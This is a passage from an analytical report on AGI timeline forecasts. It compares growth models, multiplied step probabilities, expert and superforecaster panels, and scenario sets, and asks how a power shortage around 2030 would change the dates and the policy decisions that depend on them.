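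Filtering is a reasonable way to update on new evidence if the evidence is accurate and the model is sound. But when so few paths fit, those that remain tend to have unusual combinations of parameters, and a small measurement error can select the wrong ones. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution would be below 1.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been so far off and reached no strong conclusions. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the remaining paths, so they seem safer than the February 2027 date.

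Anthropic's redactions also make the measurement hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

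*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticises the time horizons behind such forecasts. It calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. If real horizons also double every four months, which the essay disputes, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of 20 months.

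The delay applies only if the modeller sets the threshold in terms of real work but measures today's horizon on benchmarks. The uplift method avoids that mismatch because it starts from how much AI helps engineers at their jobs, although surveys of those engineers have their own biases.

Zvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is justified but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He warns against treating 2027 as the baseline, because small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date a lot. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

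If these forecasts are right, a power shortage that begins around 2030 would come too late to delay the first superhuman AI researcher. It could still slow the progress that follows, because new algorithms improve a system only after a training run that uses them, and training runs need power. The AI Futures Project added these training runs to its model in August, which lowered the model's estimated probability of very fast progress after the automated coder.

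## Ranges built from judged probabilities

A forecaster can also leave out the growth model and judge the probabilities directly. One method is to list the steps that AGI depends on, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates. Another is to ask a panel of people for dates and report the middle of their answers. Both methods have mostly given later dates than the growth models, and they make it hard to see how much of the wait is due to electricity.

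### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list five technical steps needed to reach it and five kinds of disruption that the world would have to avoid. They give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

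| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Good enough algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
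| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

The probabilities of the technical steps multiply to about 1 percent and those of avoiding the disruptions to 38 percent, so the combined probability is 0.4 percent. Sanders gives 3 percent by 2053, as an offhand guess, and 41 percent by 2100, which puts his median after the end of this century.

The 46 percent estimate for chips and power depends on how much computing AGI needs. The two authors average over a wide range of possible requirements, and in a discussion of the essay they mention 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations for training an early AGI. The low end is 15 times Epoch AI's baseline run for 2030. It would take about 460 TWh, a ninth of the electricity the United States generated in 2023, if it used the chips Epoch expected for 2030 at the utilisation of the Llama run. On the same assumptions, the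 high end would take 11,000 times the country's yearly output. Much better chips could make the low end feasible by 2043, but are very unlikely to make the high end feasible.

A power shortage changes the date in a growth model, but in this calculation it can only make a step fail. A delay in AGI from 2035 to 2040 would not affect the result, while a delay from 2042 to 2044 would count as a complete failure. The step also has little influence on the total. If chips and power were certain to be available, the estimate would rise only from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if low running costs were certain.

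### Whether the steps can be multiplied

Small errors compound when many probabilities are multiplied. If each of the five technical probabilities is a fifth too low (60 percent instead of 75, for example), their product is too low by a factor of about three.

Steps can also share causes. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25 percent if they are independent and 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. Cheap computing and large-scale chip production are plausibly correlated, since both depend on progress in the same industry.

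Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they multiply conditional probabilities, which is the correct procedure. In the example, the second step is certain once the first has succeeded, so the product is 50 percent times 100 percent. They say their forecast for chip production would be far below 46 percent if it did not assume success at the earlier steps.

The harder question is whether anyone can imagine those conditions. One critic doubted that a severe depression would be as likely as usual in a world where AI already did much of the work. The critic also noted that the existing price trend would, in two decades, produce a chip close to the one the essay imagines, which is 100 times as cost-effective as an H100. Another critic argued that the war estimate relied on chip production staying concentrated in Taiwan, although an earlier step assumes that production expands massively. Sanders called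 this "a great criticism" and accepted that the estimate might depend too much on today's factories.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a deeper objection, which using conditional probabilities does not resolve. He argued that not all the steps are necessary, because success in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the number of chips and the amount of power that AGI needs. He compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That gives 3 percent, although the actual chance is 50 percent.

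The list also contains disruptions that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. The critic who had raised the Taiwan problem added three events that could: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5 percent chance of bringing about AGI by the forecast date, the total probability rises from 0.4 to 14 percent. The critic conceded that if AGI is decades away, a lucky event is less likely to bring it about in time than an unlucky one is to delay it. But even at 1 percent each, the total is about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

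Some readers said the essay committed the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for making an outcome look improbable by listing enough stages. Others replied that businesses successfully use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. Neither side had many examples from technology forecasting. The objection about substitution is more convincing than the general charge of a fallacy because it concerns a specific flaw in this list.

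### What has happened since 2023

There is now some evidence on several of the essay's assumptions. Sanders argued at the time that investors did not expect transformative AGI soon, because a 10 percent chance of capturing 10 percent of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and AI companies' valuations and spending were far below that. Goldman Sachs now expects $7.6 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031, so this argument is now much weaker. The spending also makes the growth in chips more likely, though money alone doesn't shorten the wait for electrical transformers.

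Sanders also expected AI tools to speed up research about as much as computer tools already had. METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which counts against this expectation. But Sanders had argued that even doubling the output of a company like OpenAI would not be "path-breaking", so a single increase of that size does not refute him.

Self-driving cars were the essay's main example of slow learning in the physical world. Christiano used them to question its estimate of how much computing a brain does. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the essay's figures imply that a self-driving car would probably need more than 10¹⁶ operations per second, but the cars of 2023 used about 10¹⁴. Driverless taxis have since spread to several American cities, which suggests that the essay's estimate of the computing requirement was too high. Its assumptions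 about robots and about the cost of automating nearly every job remain largely untested.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A panel doesn't have to agree on a list of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

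The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 gives rough overall probabilities of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall median is around 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

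The range may also be too narrow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. If the published quartiles are the medians of individual experts' quartiles, they reflect only the experts' own uncertainty. A range's width is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, so such a range would be about 30 percent narrower than one that also covered the disagreement.

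The panel has also considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, ranging from AI that remains a useful assistant to AI that outcompetes the best human software engineers. Respondents could not answer that none of the three fitted. They had to forecast what share of the panel would later vote for each scenario, which critics pointed out is different from the scenario's probability. Someone certain that progress would end up halfway between moderate and rapid, for example, might expect an even split and answer 50 percent for each. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

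### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys thousands of AI researchers, has the best-known results on the effect of wording. Its 2023 survey gave medians of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a surveyor can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability.

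The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, and a later AI Impacts survey reportedly moved it to 2042. The 13-year shift is about as large as the effect of question framing, and the five-year shift is smaller, so forecasts can be usefully compared only between surveys that use the same questions. Even the institute's 2026 post contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote requires AI to beat the top human performance, while the main text requires only the 90th percentile.

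Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives earlier dates. In late July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics, which could make the date too late. But the definition doesn't require long independent work or new scientific insight, so a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

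*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a median can also move because different people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute can check for this because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity and 9 means one as important as agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters, so the same people did change their views slightly.

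### How panels have done on recent progress

In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament that asked 169 participants, among other questions, whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One result is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress, but the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show the same tendency.

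When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. At the faster pace since 2023, the year-end horizon would have been about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

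The longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Even if the horizon doubles every seven months from Mythos Preview's level, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' two medians imply that after 2026 the horizon will double only once every two and a half to three years. The rule derived by Whitfill and colleagues gives a doubling time of about 15 months even if AI companies get no additional power. The experts may expect a severe slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

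Errors about benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people who expected AGI by 2030 forecast 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can forecast benchmark scores accurately and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work. The panel's record is therefore a good reason to move its benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move its 2050 date for AGI by the same proportion.

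### Whether the dates allow for a power shortage

The panel's median expert expected AI to use 7.4 percent of American electricity in 2030. That share of the country's 2023 output is about 310 TWh, or an average of 35 gigawatts. EPRI's projection of 50 gigawatts of American AI capacity gives the same average if the data centres run at 70 percent of capacity. The experts thus seem to expect AI to get roughly as much power as EPRI projects it will need.

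The AGI date and the electricity share are separate questions, so the panel's dates don't necessarily assume plentiful power. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 may be thinking of a missing scientific idea that more power wouldn't supply. The institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its post doesn't give a date for each factor. The definition also requires a system to be on sale and cheap enough to run, so a power shortage that raised the price of computing could delay the panel's date even if the first AGI already existed.

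Conditional questions would be more informative. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because decision-makers need to know how a timeline changes under different circumstances. An interviewer could ask for the chance of AGI by 2040 with a power shortage, the chance without one, and the chance of a shortage. The three answers should combine to match the respondent's overall forecast.

Suppose a panellist gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by a given date with an energy shortage, 35 percent without one, and a 60 percent chance that the shortage occurs. The overall forecast should be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 35, or 26 percent. If the panellist's earlier overall forecast was 30 percent, they had not fully allowed for the shortage, and if it was 35 percent, they had not allowed for it at all.

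The condition has to describe a power shortage, not just low electricity use. If respondents were told to assume that AI will use less than 5 percent of American electricity in 2030, they might imagine that demand for AI had collapsed and give a late date for that reason. A better condition would be that leading developers have bought chips that they must wait at least a year to power.

Another option is to ask the panel only about the inputs and use a model to calculate the date. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which then gave a median of 2036. Forecasts of inputs can be checked within a few years, rather than the decades it may take to check a forecast of AGI in 2050. A panel could also forecast the power available to the largest training run, which would supply the electricity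 limit that the Direct Approach lacks.

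## Planning with scenarios when the date is uncertain

Governments, utilities and companies have to make decisions that depend on AGI without knowing whether it will arrive in 2028 or 2045. Scenario planning is a way to choose without first agreeing on a date. The planner works through four steps:

1. List what could change the outcome, and keep the few uncertainties that matter most to the decision.
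2. Combine them into a small number of coherent futures.
3. Test each option against every future.
4. Name the signs that would show which future is unfolding.

Suppose a planner doesn't know whether power will run short around 2030, or whether AGI needs a small or a large increase in effective compute. These two questions give four combinations. But if the increase is small, AGI arrives before the shortage would begin, so two of the four are the same scenario. The planner is left with an early arrival, an arrival in the early 2030s with enough power, and an arrival in the mid-2030s or later with a shortage.

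Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Pierre Wack and his colleagues later adapted the method for the oil company Shell. Their scenarios included a sharp rise in the oil price before the 1973 embargo caused one, which made the method famous, though much of the story comes from Shell's own planners. Wack separated true uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events already on their way. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which floods the cities downstream some days later. The supply of transformers is similar, because utilities have to order them years ahead.

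### How the published sets are built

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI. It set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of others and kept nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten storylines, and revised these with comments from 20 outside experts. It ended up with five main scenarios, most with more than one ending.

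The filtering involved a lot of judgement. CFG ruled out any future in which the United States and China race each other with large state projects but nobody has automated AI research. That rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations, and it is debatable, because governments might start such a race in the hope of automating research. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considers them plausible but less useful to policymakers. *The future of AI* explains that CFG chose its scenarios partly to be thought-provoking, so the share that ends badly does not show how likely a bad ending is.

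None of the nine questions concerns electricity. Power affects the scenarios only through the growth of the largest training run, which starts at a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario. That factor then shrinks by 10 to 30 percent a year, which CFG attributes to power, chips, data and latency together. If the shrinkage compounds, the largest run of 2030 uses about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the fastest scenario, close to Epoch AI's baseline, and 1.2 × 10²⁸ in a slower one called Big AI. These figures leave out CFG's adjustments for particular events. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of a power shortage, because the scenarios also differ in regulation, investment and the success of automated research.

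The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, come from a broader mix of methods. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, combined a review of research, interviews with experts, foresight exercises and extrapolated trends. Each scenario has two variants, such as one in which AI works well but only on digital tasks. AGI appears only as a variant of the fastest scenario. In the version for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues pair each scenario with a precedent:

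- Progress stalls: the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960.
- Progress slows: the discovery of antibiotics, which became harder after the 1960s.
- Progress continues: Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
- Progress accelerates: DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

The precedents show that technologies have followed all four patterns, but four hand-picked cases cannot show how often each occurs.

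Scenario sets also go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their stalled scenario, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take people hours. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, although OpenAI's internal data suggest under three hours on real research tasks. In the scenario where progress simply continues, AI in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every four months, it will pass one month in late spring 2027, at least for software tasks at 50 percent success. A planner should therefore update the starting point before using the set, because even if progress stalls, it would now stall at a higher level.

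The OECD assigned no probabilities because it considered the future of AI too uncertain, and the experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict how fast AI would progress. CFG considered adding probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has a similar purpose. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a tool for finding a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions. A later edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, sorts five scenarios by whether progress in AI has slowed, continued or taken off, and also varies factors such as adoption and international cooperation. One exception is appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which includes probability assessments for its projections. These look only three years ahead, so forecasters can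 soon check their estimates.

Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* is mainly about electricity. The company simulated how data centres, grid capacity, chip production and AI adoption affect one another in the United States.

| Scenario | AI's electricity use in 2030 | What shapes growth |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance Without Boundaries | 504 TWh | Nothing holds back construction, and grids become unstable |
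| Sustainable AI | 261 TWh | Efficient design and deliberate restraint |
| Energy Crisis | 186 TWh, down from 254 in 2028 | Overexpansion, then power shortfalls and emergency rules |
| Limits to Growth | 127 TWh | Slow grid connections, scarce transformers, permits and regulatory caps |

Limits to Growth, the energy-constrained scenario, has about a quarter of the electricity in Abundance Without Boundaries. If chips were equally efficient in both scenarios and computing would otherwise grow 2.56-fold a year, the rate used earlier for a developer's research computing, this shortfall would equal about 18 months of growth. For comparison, EPRI's projection of American AI capacity works out to roughly 310 TWh.

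Limits to Growth includes regulatory caps and a lack of workers as well as a power shortage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the power shortage. In the Energy Crisis scenario, electricity use falls after 2028, so developers would have to switch off computing they already had, which few growth models allow for. Schneider Electric calls all four paths possible trajectories and gives no probabilities. It sells electrical and cooling equipment to data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the efficiency investments that its Sustainable AI scenario depends on.

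### When readers take a scenario for a forecast

People can easily mistake a detailed story for a prediction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people rated a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California as more likely than one anywhere in North America, even though the second includes the first. Adding details makes a story less likely to come true, even as it makes the story easier to picture. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent.

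In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario. It describes AI taking over coding at a fictional company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true but that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to work with. He added that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication the co-authors' medians were somewhat later, and they described the scenario in a footnote as "something like our mode" (the single most likely path).

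The mode, or most likely date, comes well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose the time until AGI follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms. The mode is then 2.6 years away, but AGI has only a 21 percent chance of arriving by that date. Someone who plans around the mode would be too early about four times out of five.

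Many readers took 2027 as the authors' forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Sarma and colleagues say Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030. If 2027 is the scenario's year rather than his median at publication, that description overstates the change.

*AI 2027* follows a baseline path for electricity. Its fictional company already has 2 gigawatts spread over several campuses and is building enough to at least double that through 2026. A reader who takes the story as the expected case therefore also accepts this assumption about power, which the plot never emphasizes.

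In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable quantities had progressed about 65 percent as fast in 2025 as in their scenario. They averaged the predictions by category so that computing would not dominate. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75 percent, because seven of them concerned computing, which was mostly on pace.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. By mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 72 percent to 74.5, compared with the scenario's prediction of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph, which contained an error. The top American company's lead was zero to two months, much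 smaller than the predicted three to nine.

At 65 percent of the pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Counting from April 2025, the events would then begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. After the November revision, the authors' medians for a superhuman AI researcher were also in 2027, so the scenario is now closer to their expectations than it was at publication.

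Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for making predictions that others can check, although they graded those predictions themselves. Their grade is also of limited use for an energy-constrained forecast because it is a single pace, and applying it to future years means assuming that progress will continue at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed. A power shortage could leave progress on schedule until 2029 and then slow it sharply.

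### What climate scientists learned from RCP8.5

Climate research has the best-documented case of a reference scenario that people mistook for the expected one. RCP8.5 is a pathway in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It assumes high population growth, slow technical progress, no climate policy and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. It was near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios in the research of the time, but many later studies called it "business as usual".

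Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because coal use had stopped growing quickly and renewable energy had become cheap. They expected about 3 °C of warming under the policies of the time, compared with almost 5 °C under RCP8.5. They worried that exaggerated baselines make the cost of cutting emissions look higher than it is and can lead to defeatism.

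Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1 percent of RCP8.5 and that it remained the best match up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway, and that the match depended on high figures for land use. Other researchers keep using RCP8.5 for reasons that don't require it to be likely. A strong signal is easier to separate from natural variation in a climate model, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could produce high concentrations from lower emissions. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC considered the pathway's likelihood low but kept a similar scenario.

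An older dispute was about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without ranking them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers cannot judge a danger without knowing how likely it is, and that if experts refuse to estimate this, users will make up their own numbers, which will probably be worse. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. In their view, a probability would give a false impression of knowledge, because nobody can repeat history to measure how often people choose one path.

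Both arguments apply to a power shortage. Utilities read the forecasts, and if enough of them order transformers early, the shortage may never happen. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar effect in the chip industry, where Moore's law began as an observation and became a target that companies planned around. But a utility deciding how many transformers to order still needs to know roughly how likely the demand is. Schneider's argument seems stronger for someone with a decision to make this year, provided the estimate is given with its assumptions and updated regularly.

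The error may run in a different direction for AI, though. RCP8.5 became less plausible as real trends fell below it, whereas extrapolations of AI progress have recently more often been too slow, as Cotra found with her forecast for 2026. A planner can make the opposite mistake by treating an energy-constrained path as the cautious estimate. That path is cautious for an investor, who loses money if AGI comes late, but not for a safety regulator, who has less time if AGI comes early.

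### RAND's triggers

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advised treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for it without first agreeing on its probability. The scenarios that deserve most attention are plausible, would have large consequences, and are ones governments are unprepared for. Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking conditional questions, including how a particular policy would change the outcome.

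Planners can match the timing of each policy to the type of evidence it needs. Security measures should start as soon as developers have a dangerous capability, even before release. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Labour policy can respond to observed effects on jobs and wages, although the laws and budgets it needs take years to prepare. A power shortage would give labour ministries more extra time than security agencies, because it limits the number of copies of a system more than it delays the first one.

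The third part of the advice is to agree in advance on triggers, observable events that would make planners revise their assumptions. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Its date depends on how reliable the AI has to be. The 50 percent horizon starts at 16 hours in April 2026 and, if it doubles every four months, reaches two working weeks in early 2027. The 80 percent horizon starts at 3.1 hours and, at the same rate, reaches two working weeks in late 2027.

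Another trigger is the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. The closest public figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This looks like half the distance to the trigger, but the two measures differ in several ways:

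- RAND's trigger refers to AI research in general, and Anthropic's figure to one company that is probably ahead of most.
- Claude can lead a piece of work while people supervise it. A person can also lead work in which AI does nearly everything, which might count as substantially automated but not as led by AI.
- RAND doesn't define how to add up research. A share of tasks, of working hours and of scientific value could all give different answers.
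- Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

The true share could therefore be above or below 26 percent by RAND's standard. Even on Anthropic's measure, the two published values are weak evidence of when the share will pass 50 percent. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve starting from 1 percent reaches it in late October 2026. A government that wants to use this trigger should agree on a definition with several companies and have outsiders check the figures. Sarma and colleagues recommend standardised monitoring inside the companies but expect each company to hesitate to go first.

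RAND's largely machine-drafted text is not fully consistent about triggers. The summary calls for explicit triggers, while a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. The chapter notes that AI has passed professional exams and outgrown one benchmark after another without any single milestone changing policy much. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits a government only to a review, for example within 60 days, and leaves the response open.

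The chapter's list of indicators covers reasoning, automated research, economic effects, spending on computing and security-related capabilities. It has nothing on electricity. To tell a baseline from an energy-constrained path, a planner would have to add some:

- how many chips developers have bought but cannot yet power, and how long those chips wait
- whether the power of the largest data centre keeps doubling about every ten months
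- whether delivery times for transformers and turbines get longer or shorter

### Two decisions tested on both paths

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on some. Whether a decision belongs in the first group depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a government is considering setting up a team to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The team would need two years to become useful, and starting it in 2027 rather than 2029 would cost an extra $100 million.

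The chances below use the earlier worked example for the start of 2027. They assume that a power shortage cuts annual growth in effective compute from fifteenfold to fourfold at the start of 2028.

| | Baseline | Power shortage from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before a team started in 2027 is ready | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| AGI arrives before a team started in 2029 is ready | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| Reduction in the risk from starting now | 43.3 points | 17.2 points |

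Starting now is worth the extra $100 million if being late would cost more than about $230 million in the baseline, or $580 million with the shortage. A single serious cyberattack could cost more than either amount, so the government should start now in both scenarios and doesn't need to know how likely the shortage is.

If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, AI could still overtake human researchers in 2027, before the government's testing team is ready and before the shortage begins. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues advise giving priority to steps that can be carried out quickly. The government could hire existing testing organisations within months while it builds its own team.

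Suppose the same government is considering a retraining programme for its clerical staff, with the same two-year lead time and the same $100 million extra cost for starting now. Being late would cost $400 million in redundancy payments and rushed hiring. In the baseline, starting now avoids an expected loss of $173 million, which is more than the extra cost. With the shortage, it avoids an expected loss of only $69 million, so the government should wait.

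The government does need a probability for this decision. If it weights the two results by the chance of each path, starting now is worthwhile as long as the chance of a shortage is below about 70 percent. If developers report more and more chips that they cannot power, the government's estimate may rise above 70 percent. It should then postpone the retraining programme but go ahead with the testing team.
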